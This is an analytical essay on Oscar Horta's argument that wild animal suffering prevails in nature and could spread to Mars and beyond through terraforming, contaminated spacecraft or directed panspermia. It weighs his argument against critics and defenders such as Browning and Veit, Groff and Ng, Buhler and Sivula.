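# Oscar Horta on spreading wild animal suffering to space and the far future

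## Horta's view of how wild animals live

Oscar Horta is a Spanish moral philosopher who argues that most wild animals have bad lives and that humans could spread such lives beyond Earth. In *Animals and Longtermism* (2024), Horta and Rozas argue that space missions might carry animals to other worlds, or microbes that could evolve into sentient animals, and that an astronomical number of animals could then suffer. They grant that the danger is speculative, but think it is serious and neglected enough to deserve far more attention.

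Horta teaches at the University of Santiago de Compostela, in Galicia, and co-founded Animal Ethics, which began in 2013 and focuses on wild animals, invertebrates and future animals, all of whom other advocates tend to overlook. He told Q and Jojo (2025), in *【豆腐国际】Vol.01 Oscar Horta(西班牙道德哲学家)*, that as a small child he caught crabs and shrimps by the sea, but stopped after he saw people boil them alive. He stopped eating animals around 1993 and became a vegan a year later. He came across the idea of speciesism only after that, and it persuaded him to make defending animals his life's work.

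Speciesism is giving worse treatment or consideration, without justification, to those who do not belong to a certain species. Horta thinks that what matters is sentience, the capacity to have experiences that are good or bad for the one who has them. Wild animal suffering is the harm that animals living in nature undergo from causes such as hunger, disease, weather, parasites and predators. Suffering prevails in an animal's life when it contains more suffering than positive wellbeing for that animal.

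The argument about space uses a few more terms. Terraforming means changing another planet so that life from Earth can survive there, and directed panspermia means sending microbes or other biological material to other worlds to start life there. Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better should be a priority. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond what has existed so far.

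Whether spreading wild animals would be bad depends largely on how they live. If nearly all of them had good lives, carrying life to a barren planet might even be good.

### One survivor per parent

*Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes* (Horta, 2010) tries to refute the belief that happiness prevails in nature. Horta thinks people believe this because they picture unrepresentative animals, such as adult elephants, whales, tigers or gazelles. In *Promoting Welfare Biology as the Study of Wild Animal Suffering* (Horta, 2018), he asked a London audience to think of a wild animal and then say what had come to mind. A great many had thought of a mammal, but only one had thought of a very young animal.

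The 2010 paper starts from a standard equation for population growth, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where N is the number of animals, t is time, r is the rate at which they reproduce, and K is the carrying capacity, the largest population that the environment can maintain. While N is small, the population grows at nearly the rate r, and as N approaches K, growth slows to a stop. Biologists used r and K to sort species. K-selected species have few young and invest a lot in each, while r-selected species have a great many and invest little in each. Horta already called this division a simplification in the paper. In a 2020 podcast by the Sentience Institute, a group that studies how to widen humanity's moral concern, he said he regretted using the terms because they belong to a broader theory that made wrong predictions. He said he would rather speak of how many offspring an animal has.

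The argument still holds after this change because it depends only on arithmetic. If a pair lays 10,000 eggs in their lifetime and the population stays the same size from one generation to the next, on average two of the offspring replace their parents and the other 9,998 die before adulthood. If a pair has only four young, two still survive on average, so each extra egg means one more early death.

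Horta used these figures in the podcast against people who fear that helping wild animals might go wrong. Suppose it goes so wrong that the population drops by half: then 9,999 of the 10,000 die instead of 9,998. People who dwell on the danger of making things worse, he thinks, overlook how bad things already are. (The figures count deaths only, though. A mistake that made each death slower would not show up in them.)

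The step from early death to suffering is contested. Horta reasons that many of the young are already sentient when they die, that the usual causes of death, such as hunger, cold and predators, are painful, and that an animal who dies so soon has had almost no time for anything good, so its life contains more suffering than good. Most species have many young, including most invertebrates, fishes and amphibians. A bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs, and an American lobster lays around 8,500. There are exceptions even among insects, such as dung beetles, which lay very few eggs. But Horta points out that even if species with large broods were a minority, their dead young would probably still outnumber all the offspring who grow up. Natural selection favours whatever passes on genes, and the suffering of the young who die is a by-product.

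Horta concluded from this in 2010 that nature contains far more suffering than happiness. His later statements are more careful. Horta and Rozas write that many wild animals have lives in which suffering prevails. In the most recent statement, an interview for the Brazilian journal *Confluências* (Horta, Morgado and Ludolf 2026, *Oscar Horta*), Horta repeats that one animal per parent reaches adulthood and adds that the rest generally die young, often with a great deal of suffering, but he does not compare the total suffering in the wild with the total happiness.

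### The cod of the Gulf of Maine

Two doubts had occurred to Horta himself. Very simple animals may not be sentient, and those who die almost at once cannot suffer for long. To show that sheer numbers overwhelm both doubts, Horta worked out a case, the Atlantic cod of the Gulf of Maine. He assumed about a million adults, each laying 2 million eggs, which makes 2 trillion. One egg in ten becomes a young fish, the chance that a young fish is sentient is also one in ten, and a sentient one suffers for ten seconds before dying. That comes to an expected tenth of a second per egg, and so to 200 billion seconds, or about 6,338 years, each time the cod spawn. Over sixty years of yearly spawning the sum passes 380,000 years. (Only females lay eggs, so the true product of his assumptions is about half that, which hardly affects the point.)

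The calculation of cod suffering leaves out the happiness of the cod that survive. *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (Browning and Veit 2023) includes it. On Horta's assumptions, the young from 2 million eggs suffer for a total of 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days, while two survivors live for sixteen years each. Even if the suffering is rated 100 out of 100, the worst possible, and the adults' lives only 0.1 out of 100, barely good, total happiness exceeds total suffering. Browning and Veit say it does so by more than eight times, but their own figures give about five times (1,168 units against 231).

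Even a five-to-one lead for happiness is generous, because Browning and Veit weigh two whole lifetimes against a single spawning. Horta's sixty-year total has the cod spawn every year, and only two of all the eggs a female lays in her life become adults. Suffering equals happiness after five spawnings and is twice as great after ten. But if the adults' rating is raised from 0.1 to 1, which is still a very modest life, happiness is far ahead again. The result depends almost entirely on numbers that nobody has measured. Browning and Veit do show that it is logically possible for most lives to be bad while most of the experience is good, if the bad lives are short and the good ones long.

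Browning and Veit also doubt that the early deaths are as bad as they look. Predators tend to kill quickly, and fear can numb pain. Rats who have been exposed to a cat react less to painful stimuli, and the effect disappears when experimenters give them a drug that blocks opioids. A short life may also hold some pleasures, such as food, warmth and exploring. They suggest that merely being alive may feel mildly good, since an animal who enjoys existing will try harder to stay alive. They offer this as a plausible alternative and ask for data to test it. Their account is more plausible for a fox cub than for a newly hatched fish. As Horta told an audience in 2018, many animals look for food and die without ever finding any.

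### Ng's proof and its correction

Horta's pessimism once had a second basis, a proof by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng that no longer supports it. In 1995, Ng proposed that scientists study the wellbeing of wild animals, a field he called welfare biology, and offered a proof that suffering in nature should exceed enjoyment. Horta cited Ng's paper in 2010, and many others have cited it too. Zach Groff noted in *How much do wild animals suffer* (2019) that writers often cite several sources for the claim that all go back to Ng. Groff and Ng then corrected the proof in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (2019).

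The model assumes that feelings use up an organism's resources. Let n be the number of animals who fail to reproduce for each one who succeeds, E the enjoyment of the one who succeeds, and S the suffering of each who fails. E and S rise with the resources that go into them, C_E and C_S, but at a diminishing rate. Natural selection reaches equilibrium where nE′(C_E) = S′(C_S). Because n animals use resources on suffering for each one who uses them on enjoyment, each failing animal suffers less. Ng had assumed that this reduction could never offset the larger number of sufferers, so that total suffering, nS, would always exceed E.

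The enjoyment of an animal that succeeds can outweigh the suffering of the many that fail. If there are eight failures for every success, and each failed animal's suffering is S, total suffering is 8S. The successful animal's enjoyment is 512S if feeling grows with the three-quarter power of the resources an animal spends on it, but only 2S if it grows with the one-quarter power. At the square root, enjoyment and suffering are equal. Nobody knows the real curve, so Groff and Ng conclude that the balance could go either way and advise researchers to become somewhat less pessimistic.

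Some readers have since concluded, more optimistically, that animals who are very likely to die young probably suffer little when they do. Gloor (2026) thinks this is a mistake in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*. Sea turtles can have hundreds of young, most of whom die early, but a survivor may live another fifty to eighty years and needs pain to learn to look after its limbs. Every turtle who breeds is one of those survivors, so selection does not favour dulling the pain of hatchlings. Hunger also cannot fade just because it is common, or the animal would stop looking for food. Parasites and arthritis cause lasting pain that does the animal no good. Gloor also quotes Groff, who himself gives cost-balancing arguments little weight. The model is therefore poor evidence for either side, and Horta's case depends on what can be learned about how young animals live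 and die.

Horta's own reply, in the Sentience Institute podcast, is that he doubts enjoyment and suffering are equally easy to produce, because in human life suffering comes very easily and pleasure is much harder to get. Human experience is weak evidence about fish and insects, however.

### Bad lives and the total balance

Horta thinks it very likely that wild animals with bad lives outnumber those with good ones, perhaps by a wide margin. He also thinks that total suffering in the wild outweighs total happiness, but he is less sure of that because, as in the cod example, animals with good lives tend to live longer than those with bad ones. He says he hopes he is wrong.

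Horta is an egalitarian, so he cares especially about those who are worst off. He says he would remain very concerned even if only a minority of animals had very bad lives. In 2010 he had already expressed sympathy for the view that one should help those who suffer great harm even at the risk of lowering the wellbeing of others who are doing well. A utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, would want to reduce the suffering in a mostly happy wilderness but could still be glad that the wilderness existed. A utilitarian who shares Horta's worry about space therefore needs the stronger and less certain claim that suffering would outweigh happiness there. An egalitarian can object to a new living world even if it would contain more happiness than suffering.

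### When young animals become sentient

Even the claim about the number of bad lives depends on when sentience begins, since an embryo that dies before it can feel anything has not had a bad life. Browning and Veit report that sentience may emerge anywhere from before hatching to several months after birth, depending on the species, and that larvae with unfinished nervous systems may feel only dimly. A complex brain is costly, they add, and where survival is mostly luck a young animal gains little from being able to suffer. (Gloor's turtles tell against that last suggestion.)

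Horta concedes in the podcast that it matters whether young animals die before or after they become sentient. If nearly all the young of a species died before then, the sentient ones would be in much the same position as animals from small families, and happiness might well prevail among them. If a good many become sentient and then starve, his conclusion stands. In the example of 10,000 eggs, if 9,900 die before sentience begins, 98 of the remaining 100 animals still die young. The outcome would be substantially different only if something like 9,996 died beforehand, leaving four, of whom two grow up. Some animals also die later in development. A young bird who leaves the nest, falls and starves on the ground is certainly developed enough to suffer. Horta also believes that many animals are sentient from the moment they hatch or are born.

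Even adult invertebrates may not be sentient, and because invertebrates are by far the most numerous animals, the scale of the whole problem depends on whether they are. Horta accepted in 2010 that this doubt was a reasonable objection. Horta and colleagues answer that the evidence from behaviour and physiology does not rule out sentience in many invertebrates, and that scientists have only recently begun to study the question properly.

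### Helping wild animals

Horta wants people to help wild animals, and he points out that they already do. They rescue animals trapped in ice or mud, treat injured and orphaned ones, and feed some populations through hard winters. Vaccination helps on a much larger scale. Since the 1970s, campaigns against rabies, some of which drop edible baits from helicopters, have rid large areas of Europe and North America of the disease. The organisers mainly wanted to protect humans and domestic animals, but they also spared many wild animals a horrible death. Saving animals from one cause of death can make a population grow until hunger kills them instead, so Horta favours research on combining such help with contraception.

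For the long run, Horta puts more hope in science than in any single measure. He urges biologists to take up Ng's idea of welfare biology and to compare how much suffering different ecosystems contain. His favourite example is elephants, which eat enormous amounts of vegetation that would otherwise feed small animals with short lives and very many offspring. A landscape with elephants may therefore contain less suffering than one without them. He presents this as a hypothesis for researchers to check.

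## How life from Earth could spread to other worlds

Horta and Rozas think wild animal suffering could grow in two ways. Earth could come to hold more wild animals with bad lives, or humans could take life to other worlds. They believe the growth on Earth has already begun, because the climate is warming. This resembles taking life to other worlds, since in both cases animals move into places where few could live before.

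### A warming Earth

In the short term, warming harms some animals and makes survival easier for others. Horta and Rozas expect the greater harm to come later. Some of the largest land masses are cold, and as they warm, great numbers of animals will move in. Species with a great many short-lived young colonise new land best, while species with few young are the most likely to disappear. A region can therefore lose species while gaining individual animals, who are the ones that suffer. Horta and Rozas think people overlook this harm because they hear that warming reduces biodiversity and take that to mean fewer animals.

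They expect a decrease in the oceans, since cold water holds more life than warm water. They think the increase on land may outweigh this decrease, but they give no figures. The sea is full of small animals with huge broods, such as the cod in Horta's example, so the total could well fall.

If a barren planet became habitable, fast-breeding species would have the same head start there as on a thawing tundra. Insects can reach the tundra on their own, but life from Earth could give rise to animals on Mars only if humans took animals there, or microbes whose distant descendants became animals.

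Brian Tomasik (2014) discussed the spread of wild animal suffering to space ten years before Horta and Rozas did, in an essay based on an unfinished conference paper. He wrote that people who want to bring life to desolate planets almost always ignore that the animals would have feelings and that many would suffer enormously.

### Carrying animals

Horta and Rozas say that the spread of wild animals beyond Earth is not far-fetched, because it has already happened on a tiny scale. Their example is the tardigrade, an eight-legged animal about half a millimetre long that can survive being dried out or frozen. Researchers have tested whether tardigrades can survive in outer space since the 2000s, and in 2019 a private Israeli lander, Beresheet, crashed on the Moon with some on board. The tardigrades either died or, as Horta and Rozas say, could not have thrived there without the resources they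 needed.

Humans have put animals on another world but have not started a population there. The animals would need air, liquid water and food to survive and breed, and no other world in the solar system is known to have all three in the open. It is also unclear whether tardigrades are sentient. The crash is better evidence of how easily animals can end up on another world than of any suffering there.

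Horta also worries about animals whom humans would keep in space. He told Q and Jojo in 2025 that experimenters have already taken animals there and that several space agencies are researching how to farm them there. "Maybe we can stop it now," he said, but it will be hard to stop in the future. He did not say why, but one plausible reason is that a settlement that relied on fish tanks or insect farms for food would have to replace part of its food supply to close them.

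Farming is a different problem from wild animal suffering. Farmed animals suffer because people use them, and the people who run a farm can close it. Horta and Rozas discuss the use of animals elsewhere in their paper, and their passage on space covers only wild animals and the microbes that might become animals. A farm on Mars today could not start a wild population by accident, because any animal that escaped would soon die. If Mars became habitable, escaped animals could survive and breed. Horta's warning about stopping things in time would then apply even more strongly, because nobody can shut down an ecosystem.

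### Terraforming Mars

People would have to terraform Mars before animals could live there in the open. Nobody has started, but scientists have made serious proposals. In *The case for Mars terraforming research*, DeBenedictis, Kite and colleagues argue that it is time to find out whether terraforming can work, and they leave the decision about whether to do it to a later public debate.

DeBenedictis and colleagues describe three phases for bringing life to Mars. Mars has an average temperature of about −70°C and very thin air, so liquid water cannot last across much of its surface. In the first phase, engineers would have to warm the icy regions by at least 30°C, using mirrors in orbit, heat-trapping sheets on the ground or fine particles in the air. DeBenedictis and colleagues think this warming could happen well within a century. In the second phase, engineers would introduce microbes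 that can grow without oxygen and survive cold, radiation, low pressure, very salty water and toxic chlorine compounds. Some microbes on Earth already tolerate one or another of these conditions (one grows at −12°C), and the plan is to combine such abilities through genetic engineering and selection. In the third phase, plants and perhaps trees would spread as oxygen built up.

DeBenedictis and colleagues say that the third phase does not necessarily include animals. Photosynthesis alone would take millennia to produce enough oxygen for people to breathe in the open, but a year or two under domes a hundred metres tall. The first animals on Mars would therefore probably live indoors, among people who had chosen to bring them.

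Other scientists doubt that the open air of Mars will ever be fit for people. In *Mars as a Planet B?*, Forget, Barthomeuf and colleagues (2025) examine a 1990s idea to restore the thick carbon dioxide atmosphere that Mars once had. They write that after thirty years of exploration, its feasibility is "strongly questioned". In *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the same book, Viso, Gargaud and colleagues (2025) judge that people can probably explore Mars but lack the technology to terraform it.

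Turyshev (2026), in *Terraforming Mars*, puts numbers on the difficulty. The carbon dioxide within reach would add perhaps 20 millibars of pressure and less than 10°C of warmth. To keep body fluids from boiling without a pressure suit, a person needs about 63 millibars, ten times what Mars has now. Warming the planet with mirrors alone would take a reflecting area equal to somewhere between 7% and 70% of the surface of Mars. Oxygen is harder still. If people made it by splitting water, the least average power they would need is

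P ≈ 18.2 × p × (1,000 / t) terawatts,

where p is the oxygen pressure in kilopascals and t is the number of years the work takes. DeBenedictis and colleagues aim for 10 kilopascals. Over a thousand years that comes to 182 terawatts, roughly nine times all the power humanity uses today. Plants and microbes could do the work with sunlight instead, but then it takes the millennia that DeBenedictis and colleagues allow for.

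These papers disagree less than they seem to. The newer warming methods don't need a thick atmosphere, so Mars could become warm enough for microbes long before people could breathe there. Turyshev finds that near-term industry could plausibly cover and warm limited regions, but he finds no credible way to give the whole planet breathable air without centuries of planetary-scale industry.

But Turyshev's thresholds are for humans, and Horta's worry depends on the thresholds for the smallest sentient animals. Some small invertebrates need far less oxygen than people do. They would still need water, food and shelter from ultraviolet light, but they could live in the open long before people could breathe there without masks. They also tend to have very many young.

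None of this is close to happening. *A research roadmap for assessing the feasibility of warming Mars* (2026), which takes no position on whether warming Mars is desirable, identifies launch costs as the main outside uncertainty. Much of the hope for cheaper launches rests on Starship, the giant rocket built by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In February 2026 the company put Mars aside to concentrate on the Moon, according to Wicho (2026) in *SpaceX aparca lo de ir a Marte para centrarse en la Luna*. By July Musk was again talking of self-sustaining settlements on both, according to dpa-AFX's *SpaceX Targets Moon And Mars Colonies With AI Robots* (2026). Starship reached orbit for the first time on 28 September, though SpaceX cut the flight short for safety, according to AP's *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026). Jones (2026) writes in *SpaceX's Starship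 just turned 10 years old* that the rocket still has to demonstrate major capabilities before it can fly full missions to the Moon or Mars.

### Microbes aboard spacecraft

Spacecraft also carry life unintentionally. Horta and Rozas point out that engineers cannot completely sterilise a probe, so every mission since the first has taken some microbes into space. For sentient animals to result, the microbes would have to survive the flight, land somewhere with liquid water and nutrients, and multiply. Their descendants would then have to evolve into animals, which took roughly three billion years on Earth. Conditions on Mars today are very poor for this process to begin.

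Space agencies try to limit contamination. The Outer Space Treaty, which NASA's *Architecture-Driven Planetary Protection Considerations* (2025) quotes, requires states to explore other worlds "so as to avoid their harmful contamination". In the 1960s the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, said that a mission must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing a world of interest to Earth life that could survive and multiply there. This figure was based on the limits of dry-heat sterilisation at the time. Stricter and more detailed rules followed, including limits on how many microbes a spacecraft may carry.

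The rules are now changing. In September 2026 Jared Isaacman, the head of NASA, ordered a return to the 1 in 10,000 limit as a baseline while the agency reviews its whole approach, with recommendations due in December. The order, printed in *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman* (Cowing, 2026), favours calculating the risk of contamination over following set procedures, but keeps the existing requirements for missions that look for life. NASA (2026) had already called for experts to spend three months on the rules for Mars. On 29 September a COSPAR panel endorsed a similar change, which still needed final approval (Cowing, 2026, *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update*). It would let missions to Mars either follow the existing rules or show by modelling that they stay within the 1 in 10,000 limit.

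The limit applies to each mission separately, so the total risk grows with the number of missions. If a hundred missions each ran the maximum risk, there would be about a 1 in 100 chance that at least one would contaminate Mars. With a thousand missions, the chance would be nearly 1 in 10. The limit also covers only a fifty-year period of exploration, because a main purpose is to let scientists look for native life without finding microbes from Earth. That period is a tiny fraction of the billions of years that microbes might need to evolve into animals.

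Astronauts would make contamination much harder to prevent. NASA slides from 2024 call crews "biogenerators" and rate the threat from crewed missions as orders of magnitude greater than that from robotic ones, partly because crewed spacecraft are not sealed. DeBenedictis and colleagues accept this and conclude that scientists need to make a concerted effort to find out whether Mars has life of its own.

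### Sending life on purpose

Directed panspermia would send a spacecraft loaded with frozen microbes to another planet, without the need to send astronauts or rebuild the planet. The molecular biologist Francis Crick and the chemist Leslie Orgel worked out the idea in 1973, mainly as a hypothesis about how life might have come to Earth. In Tomasik's summary of their reasoning, a rocket flying at a thousandth of the speed of light would cover 100,000 light-years in 100 million years, and bacteria could plausibly survive the journey if frozen to near absolute zero. A mixed cargo would improve the odds that something aboard suited the new planet. Sending mice or people would be far harder. Crick and Orgel advised against infecting other planets for the time being, but they seemed to favour it if humanity turned out to be alone in the galaxy.

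Michael Mautner wants to fill the galaxy with as much life as possible, which he measures by multiplying its mass in kilograms by the number of years it exists. By that measure alone, a tonne of bacteria is worth as much as a tonne of elephants over the same period, although Mautner adds that the quality of life matters too. Claudius Gros has proposed seeding other planets with life under the name Genesis Project, but nobody has launched such a mission. He says life is beautiful and should have a chance to flourish even if humans never see the result.

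Horta and Rozas say that scientists have discussed deliberately spreading life for some time. The two papers they cite for this are about estimating contamination on Mars and preventing it on the moons of the outer planets, so work by Mautner and Gros is better evidence.

Microbes sent deliberately would still have to evolve into animals, just like those that travel by accident. But the sender could pick a promising planet and suitable microbes, and repeat the attempt many times. If the planet already had life of its own, or would have developed some later, the microbes from Earth might make little difference to how many animals ever lived there.

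### Would any wild animals go?

Tomasik doubts that wild animals will make up much of the life that spreads through space. He argues that a civilisation advanced enough to seed other planets would also send out self-replicating spacecraft, so he expects the most numerous spacefaring life to be digital. Machines would not need air, water or a terraformed planet.

Biological settlers might not want planets either. Nearly all of a planet's mass serves them only by providing gravity and shielding them from radiation, and a rotating habitat with a thick shell could do both with a tiny fraction of the material. Turyshev's results similarly suggest that people on Mars could live in covered areas but probably not in the open air. The residents of such habitats would decide which animals to bring. They might want a park with deer, but they would have little reason to build an ocean where cod produce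 millions of young.

Machines could also prepare other worlds for living settlers. The plan that dpa-AFX reported includes AI robots, but its settlements are for humans. Some people might also want wilderness around them even where it is inefficient, as people do on Earth.

The objection is strongest against the slow routes. If a civilisation spreads through the galaxy, it will probably reach and use any planets seeded with microbes long before the microbes evolve into animals. The microbes are most likely to have the billions of years they need if humans send them out and then go extinct or stay at home.

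Horta and Rozas argue that even a small probability matters when the numbers are vast. They consider the risk "nontrivial" in each of their scenarios, and the possible harm large enough to make prevention far more important than it may seem. The galaxy has at least a hundred billion planets. Even if machines took over nearly all of them, the few left to wildlife could still hold far more wild animals than Earth. A single group that had a rocket and wanted to spread life could send microbes even if nearly everyone else objected.

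This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the problem because most settlers would be machines, but it does not show how likely any of the routes is. Horta and Rozas give no probabilities, and the odds must differ enormously between a stray bacterium on a probe and a deliberate effort to build a living planet. The same reasoning gives digital minds a strong claim to attention, since they could far outnumber animals if they can be sentient at all. Horta and Rozas accept in a note that longtermists should consider the interests of such minds. Tomasik thinks some of them might even be a kind of wild animal, simulated for games or research, with digital brains lifelike enough to suffer when a predator eats them.

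## Whether new ecosystems would repeat the harm

Life on another planet would not have to involve suffering, since it might consist only of microbes and plants. If it included animals, they might fare better than animals on Earth. Horta and Rozas respond in one sentence that finite resources and Darwinian selection, which on Earth gave rise to ways of reproducing that may make suffering prevail, would operate elsewhere too. They cite the philosopher Gary O'Brien, who made the argument at length in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* (2021). O'Brien is not independent of Horta, since he thanks him for comments on the article and also writes for Animal Ethics.

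### O'Brien's argument

O'Brien asks what could justify sending microbes to a lifeless planet in the hope that a complex biosphere evolves. The senders would probably never see the result, so the justification has to be something other than human wellbeing. He focuses mostly on the outcome in which sentient animals evolve, and he thinks there are strong reasons to expect such a mission to have negative value.

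His main reason is that suffering on Earth results from structural features of natural selection, which makes it predictable on the new planet as well. The features are scarcity and antagonism, according to *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, an unsigned draft from August 2025 or later. (The author is very probably Jim Buhler. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Buhler describes a draft of his own that makes the same argument in the same numbered section. No journal seems to have published it.)

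Scarcity works the same way on any planet, because none can feed a population that grows forever. Antagonism arises because an animal can often leave more descendants by eating another, living inside it or driving it away from food.

Finite resources alone do not determine how many young die, because that also depends on how many are born. The population equation does not fix how many young animals on another planet would have, and natural selection on Earth has produced both elephants, which have few young, and cod, which lay huge numbers of eggs. The better reason to expect many short lives is that small animals need little food, so any planet can support far more of them than large ones, and a small animal can produce many eggs that each take little energy. This is only a tendency, so it might not hold on every planet.

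O'Brien also makes an argument from the ethics of having children, which does not depend on adding up suffering and happiness. He argues that creators have duties to the sentient beings they create, including a duty to give them "a reasonable chance of flourishing". But in a species that lays 10,000 eggs, each egg has a 1 in 5,000 chance of becoming an adult. By the time such animals evolved, the people who sent the microbes would have been dead for billions of years and could do nothing to help.

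One could object that sending a microbe is nothing like having a child, since a parent decides to have the child and is there to raise it, while nobody can foresee which animals, if any, will descend from a bacterium. This is a fair excuse for an engineer whose probe carries a few stray microbes, but a poor one for somebody who seeds a planet because complex life might evolve there.

### Pain as an adaptation

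Buhler thinks selection favours suffering directly. Pain steers animals away from injury, illness and predators, and he cites evidence that punishment generally guides behaviour better than reward does. An animal may also suffer frustration when it misses a reward, but it gets little enjoyment from avoiding a punishment. He therefore expects suffering to evolve even in an ecosystem nothing like any on Earth.

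This is a good argument that some suffering would evolve, but a weaker one that suffering would prevail, because how strongly a punishment affects an animal's behavior is separate from how often the animal is punished. An animal that learns quickly might need to get hurt only a few times. Buhler replies that it would need reminders, and that many painful situations are common and hard to avoid. Hunger is the clearest case. Still, Groff and Ng's corrected model, in which either suffering or enjoyment can predominate, describes natural selection in general, so it also leaves open which would predominate on other planets.

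All of this reasoning is based on evidence from one planet. Sivula (2022), in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, raises the possibility that consciousness, or the way suffering works on Earth, is an unfortunate anomaly. Earth is particularly poor evidence of how often sentience evolves, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where it did. Complex life of any kind may be rare, in which case life on most seeded planets would never develop beyond microbes.

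Buhler answers that a single example gives no reason to expect either more or less suffering elsewhere, and that the new creatures would descend from organisms that humans took from Earth or engineered. The second point is strong for insects that settlers bring to Mars, which would breed there much as they do on Earth, but much weaker for bacteria that would evolve for three billion years.

### Designed ecosystems

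People who built an ecosystem could try to design it without suffering. Sivula calls for research on whether that is possible, and Horta's hypothesis about elephants implies that it might be, at least partly. A simpler option is to bring no animals. *Kurzgesagt's most recent video promoting the introducing of wild life*, a forum post criticising a video about taking wildlife to other planets, suggests seeding those planets with plants alone. DeBenedictis and colleagues' plan for Mars would allow this.

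Such a design would be hard to keep in place. Suppose engineers stock a lake with a fish that lays ten eggs instead of 10,000. If a mutant lays twenty and its young survive nearly as often as the others, its descendants will replace the rest. Selection would gradually undo the design unless somebody kept correcting it. People living on Mars could perhaps make those corrections, but nobody could on a planet around another star.

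Buhler grants that humanity might want to solve the problem and succeed, but says that anyone who expects this needs strong evidence, and that so far there is none. He is right about the evidence. However, people able to build a planet-wide ecosystem would know far more ecology than anyone does now. The case against sending microbes to distant stars is therefore much stronger than the case against a closely managed park on Mars.

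### If wild lives are good on balance

The most direct defence of creating new ecosystems is that their animals would experience more happiness than suffering. Buhler notes that the philosopher Jeff Sebo has argued that classical utilitarians should consider terraforming to create as many happy nonhuman beings as possible.

Buhler thinks the evidence that wild animals are happy on balance is far too weak to act on. He adds that "more pleasure than suffering" is too vague to settle anything. Two people could agree on every fact about how wild animals live and still disagree about whether to create new ecosystems. One may think a turtle's pleasure in eating makes up for the early deaths of most of her siblings, while the other may think no amount of pleasure can make up for an animal burning alive in a wildfire.

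He also thinks a surplus of pleasure is not enough to justify creating an ecosystem. His example is Ursula K. Le Guin's fictional city of Omelas, where most people's happiness depends on the endless misery of one child. Many people would refuse to create Omelas even though happiness there far exceeds suffering. The parallel is not exact, because the child's misery keeps the city happy, while most hatchlings who starve make nobody happier. But among cod, thousands suffer and one flourishes, the reverse of Omelas, so anyone who would refuse to create the city has at least as much reason to refuse to create the cod.

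Horta's egalitarianism suggests that he would have a strong reason not to create a biosphere with many good lives and many terrible ones, even if its happiness exceeded its suffering, though he does not discuss this case. Seeding a barren planet, where nobody is badly off, would create animals who are very badly off, and the good lives of others would not help them. Horta and Rozas hold that we should care equally about all individuals who will exist in the future, but happy animals who are never created are not among them.

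An egalitarian who also cares about total wellbeing might still accept a new ecosystem with one terrible life among a billion good ones. Horta has not said how much extra weight the worst off should get, so the egalitarian argument against new ecosystems is most secure in the case he thinks likely, where bad lives far outnumber good ones.

### Life as a value in itself

Other defenders of seeding say that life is valuable whether or not anyone enjoys it. Mautner's "biotic ethics", as Tomasik describes it, values DNA-based life for its own sake, including the cycles in which genes and proteins reproduce themselves. On this view, happy conscious life may deserve some preference, but perhaps only because it motivates people to create more life. In *Greening the Universe*, Owe (2022) bases a case for expanding into space on the value of whole ecosystems.

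Sivula sets out the argument for spreading life most carefully. Earth will stay habitable for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, while some small, dim stars can shine for trillions. Sivula holds that life is valuable in itself, or at least that its existence is better than its absence. Life may also be rare, and humanity may destroy itself before it can send any elsewhere. Sivula concludes that humanity has a duty to spread life, unless something outweighs that duty.

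Sivula adapts a well-known thought experiment to support the claim that life has value of its own. The last person alive knows that all life on Earth will end painlessly after her death. She could save some of it with a fair amount of effort but chooses not to. Sivula says most of us think she acts wrongly, although no human is left to harm. He also argues that adding life seems safe under moral uncertainty. More life may be better, better up to a point, or neither better nor worse, but he says no reasonable view holds that creating life is bad, other things being equal.

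Sivula accepts that other things are not equal if the new life suffers. Thought experiments that compare a living world with a lifeless one seldom mention what the animals experience. People who picture a meadow may prefer the living world, but they might answer differently if they pictured what hatchlings go through. Sivula notes that one could still prefer a galaxy with life even if it held more suffering than happiness. He says this will not persuade people who worry about suffering unless they recognise several kinds of value and place a very high value on life's existence. Buhler finds it presumptuous to decide on another being's behalf that it should exist for reasons unrelated to how its life feels.

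The dispute is sharpest over sentient life. Someone who values all living things equally can be content with spreading bacteria and plants, since having animals around would not make them more valuable. Someone who values only complex or sentient life wants to spread the animals who might suffer. But nobody can guarantee that microbes sent to a distant planet will stay microbes, so even someone who values all life equally has to take Horta's worry seriously.

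Horta and Rozas do not answer this defence in their passage on space. They accept that people can be longtermists for the sake of biodiversity or human culture, but their own view concerns the interests of individuals. On that view, an ecosystem matters only because of what happens to the sentient beings in it.

### The logger argument

*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* describes an objection called the "logger argument". According to this objection, anyone who thinks life in the wild is too bad to create on Mars must also favour eliminating it on Earth. Favouring that is plainly wrong, the objection goes, so opposing the spread of wildlife must be wrong too. The name comes from Tyler John and Jeff Sebo's phrase "logic of the logger", for the idea that we should destroy animals' habitats for the animals' own good. Buhler has not found exactly this argument in the literature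 but says versions of it are very common in conversation.

He replies that it is wrong to conceive a child one intends to abandon, but it does not follow that anyone should kill orphans. The vast majority of existing animals seem to want to stay alive, a desire that animals who do not exist cannot have. Following John and Sebo, he adds that exterminating wild animals would have a bad influence on human values.

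The reply works for anyone who thinks that killing is worse than not creating. It works less well for a utilitarian who thinks that total welfare in nature is negative and that only totals matter. For that person, the case against habitat destruction depends on side effects, such as its effect on human attitudes, and these might be small. Horta, who wants to help the animals who exist, is not in this position. He and Rozas do not discuss the logger argument.

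Buhler accepts that his arguments count equally against bringing animals to places on Earth that have almost none, such as polar land, deserts and dead zones in the sea. This conclusion fits Horta and Rozas's worry about animals moving into regions that climate change is warming.

### What nobody could undo

Nobody knows whether a new biosphere would be good or bad, and Buhler argues that this uncertainty favours waiting. People who decide not to seed a planet can change their minds later. Once life has taken hold, it may last for billions of years or longer, and engineers would have made it as hardy as possible to help the project succeed.

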